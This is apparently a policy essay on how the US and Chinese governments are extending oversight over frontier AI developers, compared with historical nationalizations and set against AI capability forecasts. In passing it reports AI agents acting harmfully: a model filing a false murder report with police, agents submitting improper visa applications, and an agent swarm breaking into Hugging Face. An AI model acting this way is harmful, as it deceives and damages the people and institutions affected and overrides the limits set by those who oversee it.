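President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 put frontier AI developers under binding federal oversight for the first time. Companies had to share safety test results and tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any known model had needed at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. According to the Cairo Review, the order made it normal to treat such models and clusters as national security assets that the state is entitled to see. Officials gained a right to information, much as British ministers did in 1773.

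President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finalized them. Parliament's acts bound the East India Company until Parliament passed new ones, whereas a new president could end Biden's order with a signature. Some binding rules existed at state level. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but does not let officials stop a release.

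Voluntary testing continued under both Biden and Trump. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the testing, but soon took down the web page with the announcement. The Cairo Review links the removal to a dispute inside the administration over how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos model without a clear legal framework.

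The same dispute delayed a new executive order, which the administration pulled back in late May 2026 and issued in slightly modified form in June. The order allowed developers to give the government access to a powerful new model for 30 days before release, while agencies tested it in classified settings. It did not require developers to take part or to obtain a licence. Agencies could learn what a model could do and start planning to use it, but they could not block its release.

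### Fable 5

In the same month, the government did restrict access to Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had prepared for the general public. It used an export-control directive, and the model was offline for roughly 18 days. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The government gave no evidence or details. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions.

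Officials apparently heard about the problem from Amazon's cloud division. The Cairo Review raises another possible explanation, that classified information showed Chinese actors gaining some access to Mythos, but says this was probably not the main reason. The administration lifted its export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June.

The directive was binding because violating export controls can be a crime, so the government had the final say over one model for about two and a half weeks. Congress created those controls mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, and the administration applied them to a commercial product that its developer had judged ready for release.

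The government had no established way of using that power. When Parliament created the Board of Control in 1784, it specified who would sit on the Board and which decisions they could change. In the Fable 5 case, as The Cairo Review reconstructs it, intelligence agencies, White House officials, Anthropic and its cloud supplier improvised a process. Afterwards it was still unclear which of them could decide whether to release, delay or change a model.

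Amazon's part in the case suggests that cloud companies may become informal regulators. They host the models, can see some signs of misuse, and can reach senior officials quickly. But Amazon has conflicts of interest, because it has invested in Anthropic and also develops its own models. A licensing agency would at least have rules about such conflicts.

Also in June, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had reasons to cooperate because it wants government contracts and needs official help with power supplies and permits. The Fable 5 directive also showed what the government could do to a developer that did not cooperate. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to new models and continuous consultation about major launches, whether or not any rule requires it.

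### An unpublished framework

The June order left the details of early access to a framework that officials had yet to write. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) found at the end of July that basic questions were still open, including how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models, and whether participation was really voluntary. The administration finished the framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration had still not released the text a month later.

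By October, Conner (2026) had called the framework a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing a model with foreign governments. Conner's label may prove too strong, since a company that refuses to take part breaks no known rule. But it does describe how a developer might experience the system after June, when one model went offline on the government's orders and another launched late at its request. Secrecy also makes the framework harder to contest, whereas the East India Company's directors could quote an act of Parliament when they objected to paying for extra regiments in 1788.

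### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to:

- monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical threats;
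- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works;
- have an independent outside evaluator check it too;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge and sets up no government certification, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Trump's AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no government auditor and no common testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, which had at least brought in government testers before a release.

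The Accord did allow for later legislation. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its statement that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In an order signed the same day, Trump also told the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and asked for a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. The name change is mostly publicity, but any future licensing law would need such a definition to specify which systems it covered.

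Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that will coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. It has 120 days to review the risks and existing laws, so its recommendations are due in early February 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter requires it to address threats without overregulating, and Clayton had already rejected a pause in development.

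The Force nevertheless began giving instructions almost at once. On 10 October it told AI companies to immediately report any incident involving an out-of-control AI agent or face the consequences, according to *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police, and that the company had waited more than two months before telling them.

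The instruction probably did not make reporting compulsory, although TRT Haber describes it as the start of compulsory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that Clayton was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory a week after the instruction. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) dates the Force's first meeting to the last week of October, more than two weeks after the instruction. A company that ignored the instruction might have faced an investigation or lost official goodwill, but it is hard to see which law it would have broken.

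Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton also said officials had "immediately" told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and fix their systems. Officials were again directing a developer without any published procedure, though this instruction concerned repairing damage rather than releasing a model.

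Outside groups tried to give the Force more specific proposals. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The plan would restore a reporting duty like the one in Biden's order and extend it to a subject that the order had not singled out.

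### Amodei's request for a power to block

Few company heads in the historical cases asked the state to take the final say from them. The German East Africa Company did suggest that the empire take over its coast, but the company was running out of money. Amodei, by contrast, called for the government to have the power to stop releases while Anthropic was raising record sums.

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei first called for the government to block dangerous AI models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted Trump's order to go further by requiring tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* adds that a government agency could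 block a model or withdraw one already in use. Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before airlines can fly them.

Anthropic then objected when the government restricted Fable 5 the same month. The two positions are compatible, because a company can accept that an agency should be able to stop a release and still want to see the evidence for doing so. But the case shows that a developer may view this power differently once officials use it.

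In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this argument into proposals for legislation and listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier".

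The Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes limits on model training proposed by the head of Anthropic. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests, and evaluators inside each company would have much the same access as its employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up.

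The first three principles would mostly create binding oversight. The power to block would give the state the final say over more than releases. A company can use an unreleased model for months to build the next one. If an official controlled only sales, the company's most capable system might do research in its own data centres that nobody outside the company had reviewed.

Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. It also moved the first phase of training for its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals,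 which is an obvious reason to want a law that binds everyone. Amodei also argues that the public would be at risk if even one company backed away from its voluntary promises.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from filling them with harmless material. He says Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy SB 53 but treats a separate policy as the real one. AI companies also have not given the evaluators already working inside them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

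Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Neither that bill nor Amodei's outline had become law by early December.

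### The case against licensing

One argument against licensing comes from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the Force. He warns that large companies can use safety rules as a "moat" against competitors. Rules of the kind Amodei proposes would apply to very few companies at first. But a new developer would become subject to them just as it began to catch up with the leaders, when it had the least money to spare for evaluators and waiting periods.

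Clayton says that consumer protection and product liability laws already cover harm from AI, and Ferguson's agency has opened an investigation into several leading developers. Liability makes companies pay after harm occurs, so it works best for harms that are limited and easy to trace. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, and would not let a company escape it by showing that it followed the safety rules. Clayton also cites aviation as a case where the government promoted both an industry and its safety. That example supports Amodei's position more than Clayton's, because aviation safety depends on official approval before an aircraft carries passengers.

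Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that underlies many calls for strict control. He points out that Nvidia's chips also run video games and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". The Cairo Review says he has a point, because the more company leaders describe AI as a weapon, the stronger the case for treating their companies like weapons makers. Huang has a financial interest, however, since strict controls would restrict the chips he sells. His argument is also about general-purpose hardware, so it has little bearing on a particular model that its own developer considers too dangerous to release.

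Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the Accord "a significant positive step" and said its controls and audits should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. That depends on the companies choosing strict evaluators and listening to them. Many people would probably want more than a promise after a summer in which a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

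A government may also lack the staff to run a licensing system. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposal to require testing by CAISI before a model is released. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the rule would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

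If the agency had the power to block releases, its delays would keep possibly harmless models off the market, whereas now they favour the developer. Users in other countries might then turn to freely available Chinese models, whose supply does not depend on Washington. The Cairo Review expects the Fable 5 restriction to have some of this effect already.

### Two accounts of gradual control

Cheng and Katzke, who introduced the term "soft nationalization" for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2024, thought outright state ownership was unlikely because American politicians generally prefer private competition, and because companies such as Google and Microsoft are worth trillions of dollars and have built AI into the rest of their business. Cheng and Katzke instead described 13 groups of measures a government might combine, including limits on computing power, checks on customers,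 security rules for staff and purchases of shares. The measures in each group range from ordinary regulation to near-direct control, and the government would choose among them as its fears about national security grew.

The Cairo Review puts such measures in order. Its three stages are visibility (reports and tests), conditional permission (control over training runs, releases and users) and operational integration (classified work and priority access to computing power). The essay lists four developments that could push Washington to that third stage or beyond:

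1. A model passes a widely recognised danger threshold, for instance in hacking or biology.
2. The government learns too late about a major training run or release, or cannot evaluate it independently.
3. The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
4. A foreign shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The record up to December 2026 is more irregular than either account.

| Measure | Legal status | Government power over releases |
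|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, October 2023 to January 2025 | Binding | None |
| Testing agreements, from August 2024 | Voluntary | None |
| Early access order, June 2026 | Voluntary | None |
| Fable 5 directive, June 2026 | Binding, with an improvised process | Access restricted for roughly 18 days |
| Request to delay GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Informal | Delay, with the company's consent |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Officially voluntary, unpublished | Unclear |
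| Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | None |
| Order to report incidents, October 2026 | Unclear | None |

The stages did not come in order. The government blocked access to Fable 5, a second-stage measure, although it had no general right to the information that belongs to the first stage. An official who wanted to restrict a model in June 2026 had to rely on whatever the developer, a cloud company or the intelligence services reported. Parts of the third stage had begun even earlier, since defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024.

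Soft nationalization fits this disorder better, but partly because it is so broad that almost any new intervention could count as one of its 13 groups of measures. A fairer test is whether government control has grown over time, as Cheng and Katzke expected. Officials intervened more in 2026 than in 2024, but Trump's repeal of the reporting duty and the Accord's reliance on self-policing show that control can also shrink or stand still, even as AI becomes more capable.

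The four triggers have had a weaker effect than The Cairo Review might suggest. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos came close to the first, and the two-month silence about the Philadelphia incident resembled the second on a small scale. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks relates to the third. Yet in the autumn the administration chose a voluntary accord and a 120-day review. Perhaps none of these events was frightening enough, or perhaps an administration opposed to regulation will respond to each scare with a directive or a telephone call, without changing the law.

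The Cairo Review expects soft nationalization to advance less through legislation than through improvised responses to crises, and the events after June mostly support this. Governments can gain control this way within days, but they can also lose it within weeks, as happened with Fable 5. British ministers, by contrast, kept the powers they won in 1784 because those powers rested on an act of Parliament.

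Both accounts may underestimate how far a very frightened government would go. Lawsuits, share prices and a preference for private enterprise restrain officials who see AI as an important industry, but they might matter much less to officials who believed a company was about to build something more powerful than the state. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate plan.

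### China's preference for steering

The Chinese state has many ways to influence AI companies without nationalizing them, which an essay in the Cairo Review calls "state steering". Companies must register their models with the authorities and submit to reviews of their cybersecurity and use of data. State bodies are large customers, and officials can affect which companies get computing power. Because the government can already delay a product, offer a contract or cut off a supply, it has less need to own the company. The essay therefore calls it partly true but misleading to assume, as American commentators often do, that China could nationalize its AI companies overnight.

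Computing power is probably the most important of these tools, because American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China. The agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies is pressing them to invest in data centres and work with private AI developers. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for state purchases and leasing of computing services, and for national monitoring of their distribution. Private developers that use these services keep their owners and managers, but depend more on the state with each model they train.

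Chinese leaders also have reasons not to go further. Their AI companies rely on young engineers with other job offers, on open research and on fierce competition between cities. In 2025 China passed a law to promote the private economy, and its policy documents give considerable attention to salaries and to movement between companies and research institutes. Chinese officials have the same reason as American ones to fear that researchers would resign after a takeover, but they can act on that fear before taking over a company.

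According to the essay, Beijing would likely consider tougher measures if an indispensable company resisted official guidance, if a model caused a serious safety or political incident, or if a crisis over Taiwan threatened the supply of chips. It might also do so if there were evidence that an American company had passed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese developers used foreign data centres beyond the state's control. Even then, Beijing would probably begin by imposing stricter licences, requiring government access and placing Communist Party officials deeper inside the company.

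China therefore seems further from formal nationalization than many Americans think, but closer than the United States to having the final say. Its government does not need to wait for a charter renewal or a crisis to intervene. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing may steer its companies so heavily that they stop experimenting, while Washington may leave its companies alone until an emergency forces it to intervene hastily and on uncertain legal grounds.

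## Whether decades of absorption could fit into a few years

In an emergency, a government can take control of a company within days, but the Dutch and English states took generations to absorb their East India Companies. For most of that time nobody was seriously trying to change who was in charge, so the total time is a poor guide to how long the work of absorbing them took.

### The cases side by side

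In the table, a dash means the state skipped the stage or the stage has no clear date. "Transfer" includes temporary possession of a company's assets and the conservatorships of 2008.

| Case | To binding oversight | From oversight to final say | From crisis to transfer | Legal basis | Did control last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | 45 years for its accounts, 188 for its rule in Asia | About 6 years | 15 years from the war, 13 months from the revolution | Decree of 1795, constitution of 1798 | Yes, where Britain had not taken the territory |
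| English East India Company | 8 years | 11 years | About 15 months | Acts of 1773, 1784 and 1858 | Yes |
| Royal Niger Company | None, because the charter imposed it | — | About 6 months from the decision | Revocable charter of 1886 | Yes |
| US railways | — | 30 years | Under 9 months from entering the war | Statute of 1916 | 26 months, then stronger regulation |
| US steel mills | — | — | Hours before a strike | None that the Supreme Court accepted | 55 days |
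| British Steel | — | — | Nearly 16 months, with the final say after 18 days | Acts of 2025 and 2026 | Yes, so far |
| US atomic energy | None, because the state built the industry | — | — | Act of 1946 | Final say yes, sole ownership of fuel for 18 years |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | — | — | 39 days from the rescue law | Statute of 2008 | Yes, for more than 17 years |
| US frontier AI developers | — | Over two and a half years, for one model | No transfer | Executive order, then export controls | No: 15 months for the reporting duty, roughly 18 days for the model |

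States moved fastest when they had written down their powers before they needed them. British ministers put clauses into the African charters that let the government direct the companies and revoke the charters, so they began with powers that Parliament had taken 19 years to acquire over Bengal. Congress authorized the president to take control of transport in wartime 16 months before Wilson did so.

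A state that takes over a company quickly could keep control briefly or for a very long time. Federal control of the US railways had a time limit. The conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which began in 2008, were also meant to be temporary, but they have lasted longer than the Royal Niger Company's charter did.

The table probably makes states look more capable than they are, because it includes only companies that a government took control of, at least briefly. A company that a government should have restrained but never did has no date of transfer, so it cannot appear in the table.

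### Converting years into AI progress

Dividing an interval by the doubling time of AI time horizons gives the number of doublings that would fit into it. The conversions below use two doubling times: seven months, which METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, and four months, which is closer to recent estimates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that two forecasters at the AI Futures Project had cut their estimates from 5.5 months, Daniel Kokotajlo to 4 months and Eli Lifland to 4.5.

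Some of the historical intervals convert as follows:

- The 39 days of 2008 equal about a third of a doubling at four months, so the horizon would grow by a quarter.
- The 15 months from the Indian Rebellion to the act of 1858 equal 3.75 doublings at four months, or growth of about 13 times. At seven months they equal 2.1 doublings, or about 4 times.
- The 22 months from the company's refusal to recall Hastings to Pitt's India Act equal 5.5 doublings at four months (45 times) and 3.1 at seven months (9 times).
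- The 11 years from the Regulating Act to Pitt's India Act equal 33 doublings at four months, or growth of 8.6 billion times.

The last figure is absurd because it would take a model from a one-hour horizon to one of more than four million years of full-time work, longer than any task a human has ever done. The trend must slow, or the measure must become meaningless, long before then. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list a related problem among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. They do not know what horizon a model would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

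The conversion is more useful over a year or two. If the trend holds and a legislature takes as long as Parliament did in 1857 and 1858, its law will first apply to models with horizons 4 to 13 times as long as those of the models that prompted it. An agency that can act within 39 days under an existing law will deal with nearly the same models throughout.

But a horizon 13 times as long does not make a model 13 times as dangerous, or its developer 13 times as hard to overrule. Much of the growth has come in work that a computer can check. Newsroom America notes that the training method behind the gains in coding and mathematics is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The doubling time may also be wrong, though nobody has yet been able to check. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have timed more skilled people on its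 harder tasks, which would distort the trend, and has asked METR for the data.

The conversion also doesn't show whether a state could work faster, because it holds political speed constant. The English case gives a rough idea of how much time could have been saved. The three main acts took about 10, 22 and 15 months from the events that prompted them, or just under four years out of 85. Without any of the waiting, Parliament would still have needed those 47 months, which is enough time for nearly 12 doublings at four months each, so it would still be far behind.

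### What a state cannot hurry

In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Legislatures and courts can act faster than this suggests. Britain passed its steel law in a day, Congress settled the terms for the railways in 12 weeks, and the Supreme Court ruled on the steel seizure within 55 days of Truman's order. The first final ruling on Anthropic's exclusion from defence work took about six months, but a judge blocked some of the government's measures within weeks.

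Some of the remaining delay has a purpose. Judge Lin ruled against the government partly because it had given Anthropic no chance to respond before punishing it. A government that skips notice and evidence may lose more time than it saves if a court undoes its decision. It may also act on a mistake, and in the Fable 5 case a mistake would have been hard for anyone outside the government to detect.

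Political agreement is harder to speed up than legislative procedure. Lawmakers have to settle who will hold a new power and what will limit it, and a dispute over those questions brought down the British government in 1783. AI systems can draft bills quickly, but they cannot make two parties trust each other with the power to stop a company's work.

A slow law may also describe models that developers have already replaced. jhallard calls government access to a single model a depreciating asset, because within about three months the model is no longer the best available, and within a year it may be behind what a capable hobbyist can run at home. A list of tests written into a statute might also be useless before the statute took effect, since METR's enlarged task suite became unreliable for the best models within about four months.

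Legislators can avoid much of this by regulating companies' decisions instead of describing their models. Pitt's India Act gave ministers power over the directors' despatches, whatever they said, rather than listing the policies ministers could change. Ministers used that power for 74 years, while the company lost its trade and conquered much of India. An AI law could similarly cover every large training run and release by certain companies, and let an agency update the thresholds. The agency would need people who understood the models, who are scarce.

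Companies may gain influence faster than governments can hire the experts they need. According to Common Dreams, Dalrymple writes that about 40 per cent of members of Parliament held East India Company shares, and that more than a fifth of the company's directors sat in Parliament at some point. Months before the 2026 US elections, political groups backed by cryptocurrency, AI and pro-Israel donors had together spent more than $180 million on them. In 2025, the US Army commissioned OpenAI's chief product officer and the technology chiefs of Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. This gives the army expertise, but it also gives those companies a connection inside the army.

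Independent testers depend on the companies too. Mother Jones reports that METR has access to Anthropic at the company's discretion, and that a person who co-wrote METR's November report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR takes no money from AI companies and has since tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. A government agency would recruit from the same small group of people and, unlike METR, would have to compete with the companies' salaries on a public budget.

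Members of Parliament who held East India Company shares did not prevent the acts of 1773 and 1784, so corporate influence may delay or weaken a law without stopping it. But if a state has only two or three years to act, a delay might be enough to keep it from acting in time.

### Where a state could save time

A government could shorten the process most by stopping once it had the final say over a company's decisions, because 74 of the 85 years in the English case came after that point. The final say would be enough for a government that wanted only to block dangerous training runs and releases. It would still have to complete the first two stages within a few years, whereas Parliament took 19 years to complete them after the East India Company was granted Bengal's revenues.

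Earlier oversight can also make the last step quick, as it did in 1858. Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare for AI by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They think people who disagree about whether to halt could still agree that governments should be able to. The idea resembles the army spending law of 1916, which Congress passed before it decided to enter the war. An off switch for AI would need much more than a clause in a spending law, because officials would have to know where the chips were and whether a company had stopped.

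A crisis can make governments act faster, but the summer of 2026 suggests that it has to be severe. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the government responded in September with a voluntary accord. In his September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack on that scale would probably make Congress act faster than anything in 2026 did.

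Relying on a crisis assumes that the state will still be able to respond afterwards. The 1857 rebellion threatened British rule in India, but Parliament was safe in London and could keep debating. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, told an audience in November there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months the world would see a disaster that killed very large numbers of people or the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones calls that timing an outlier even among people who worry about AI professionally. But if the first severe crisis were of that kind, the state might be unable to pass an equivalent of the act of 1858.

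Officials could use AI to speed up their own work. Models could compare an AI company's safety report with its test records, look for gaps in a draft rule, or read through the comments on it. Such tasks took up most of clerks' time in the East India Company's day, when the Board of Control had to review every despatch by hand. But models are least reliable at the work regulators most need. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Newsroom America adds that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

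The state would also have worse tools than the companies it supervised. A developer can give its staff a new model months before anyone outside has it, and many OpenAI employees use computing worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. An agency could match that only with a very large budget and a legal right to early access. Even then, it would rely on a company's own model to check that company, so it would want to compare the results with those from a rival's model.

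### Whether a rapid takeover would keep what it seized

If a government managed to take over a frontier AI developer in weeks, it would acquire computers, contracts and model weights. But jhallard argues that the most valuable knowledge is tacit, held in people's habits and judgment rather than written down. Researchers choose settings for a training run partly by instinct, and sometimes cannot explain why an experiment worked. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each, but by his account this had not reproduced the teams they left, and Meta still had not returned to the frontier.

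In jhallard's scenario of a developer that falls behind under government pressure, the decline begins before anyone resigns. People stop working late, write memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long as usual to deliver the model the government ordered. The first to leave are probably those who work on AI safety and object most to the order, and their replacements have to learn systems that only the people who left understood. If the government then guarantees the company's debts, it will want security clearances for sensitive work, which limit which employees may talk to each other.

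Governments can reply that they usually leave people in their jobs. Wilson kept the railways' officers, Truman kept the steel companies' presidents, and the Crown kept the staff of the East India Company's head office. The atomic project even attracted scientists who might have refused to work for the army in peacetime. These precedents suggest that a state can keep an organisation running after taking it over. But trains, furnaces and tax offices can run for a long time on existing routines, whereas an AI developer that still uses last year's routines will be behind its rivals.

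The objection is much weaker if the state only wants to prevent something. Officials who order a company not to release a model need to find out whether it has complied, but they do not need its researchers to work with enthusiasm, or at all. Resignations could even make a dangerous project less likely to succeed, although some researchers might take their knowledge to another developer or country. A government that expects to use the models for its own defence has more to fear from resignations than one that only wants a veto.

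jhallard also thinks the researchers' bargaining power may not last. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and each success reduces the number of people whose departure would hurt. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. One run by 15 executives with mostly automated research would be more like a defence contractor, and the US government has long experience of those. A patient government might therefore gain control at less cost by waiting, an outcome he calls "nationalization by patience".

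Waiting is dangerous because the automation that would make a company easier to take over would also let it improve its models faster and with fewer people watching. If researchers could no longer slow a project by resigning, the company's executives would be free of one of the few existing checks on them, and so would a government that seized the company at that point. A state would do better to obtain the final say while the researchers are still there, even if it took ownership later or never.

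### Three timetables

How much of this matters depends on when AI can do most of the research that now requires people. Forecasts of that date changed a lot during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

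Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward again on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was METR's November report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up.

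The forecasters' dates vary somewhat by method. Extrapolating from companies' reports of how much AI helps their staff gives mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's record of automating its own tasks gives late 2027. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure. But in August even the most aggressive version of that model put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. The forecasters acknowledge this and have not settled on an explanation, so the model could also be wrong in the other direction.

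Others who take the risk seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, though he would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's data showed only a small increase in the pace of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Naam thinks the forecasters have mistaken performance on tidy tests for performance on real work. Mowshowitz says a plan should work whether events move as fast as the 2027 forecast or take longer.

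**If advanced AI arrives by 2028**, a government would have two years at most. Parliament passed both the Regulating Act and Pitt's India Act in less time than that, but it took 11 years to discover that the Regulating Act was inadequate and replace it. The recommendations of Trump's Super Intelligence Force are due in early February 2027. If Congress then took as long as Parliament did in 1772 and 1773, it would pass a law in December 2027, by which time the AI Futures forecasters expect the superhuman researcher to exist. The government would probably have to take the final say before it acquired the expertise. It could do this badly, as with Fable 5, or it could prepare an emergency statute in advance, with a named official, a standard of evidence and a quick route to a judge.

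If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s, Congress would have five or six years to act. It could pass a weak reporting law, find out within two or three years what companies were leaving out, and strengthen it. The Dutch provinces took about as long to get from a committee that could read the company's papers to one that ran the company. But a new president will take office in January 2029 and could cancel any executive order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's, so only a statute would be likely to last long enough for officials to learn from it.

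**If advanced AI arrives near 2050**, gradual absorption becomes a reasonable model. Governments would have twenty-three years, slightly longer than the period from the grant of Bengal's revenues to Pitt's India Act. A government could set up an agency, train its staff and correct its mistakes without an emergency. But it could also do very little. Parliament passed almost no important legislation on India between renewals of the East India Company's charter, and AI companies have no charters to renew. Legislators could create the same pressure to act by making any AI law expire after a few years, though a deadlocked Congress might then let it lapse.

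The two later dates are hard to reconcile with a doubling time of four months. Six years would contain 18 doublings, enough to lengthen a one-hour horizon to about 130 years of full-time work. If companies still needed human researchers in 2032, either the trend would have slowed or time horizons would have been the wrong measure. Both are possible, because progress has depended on huge increases in spending that may not continue, and more of the same training may not give models the skills they lack. The conversion into doublings therefore applies mainly to the first timetable. A longer timetable would give states more years to act, and AI would change less in each of them.

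### "An extra year or two"

A state could also gain time if companies slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He also wants the public to have more time to debate how society should use AI, but most of his case concerns technical research.

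Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, he followed the plan with an outline for legislation.

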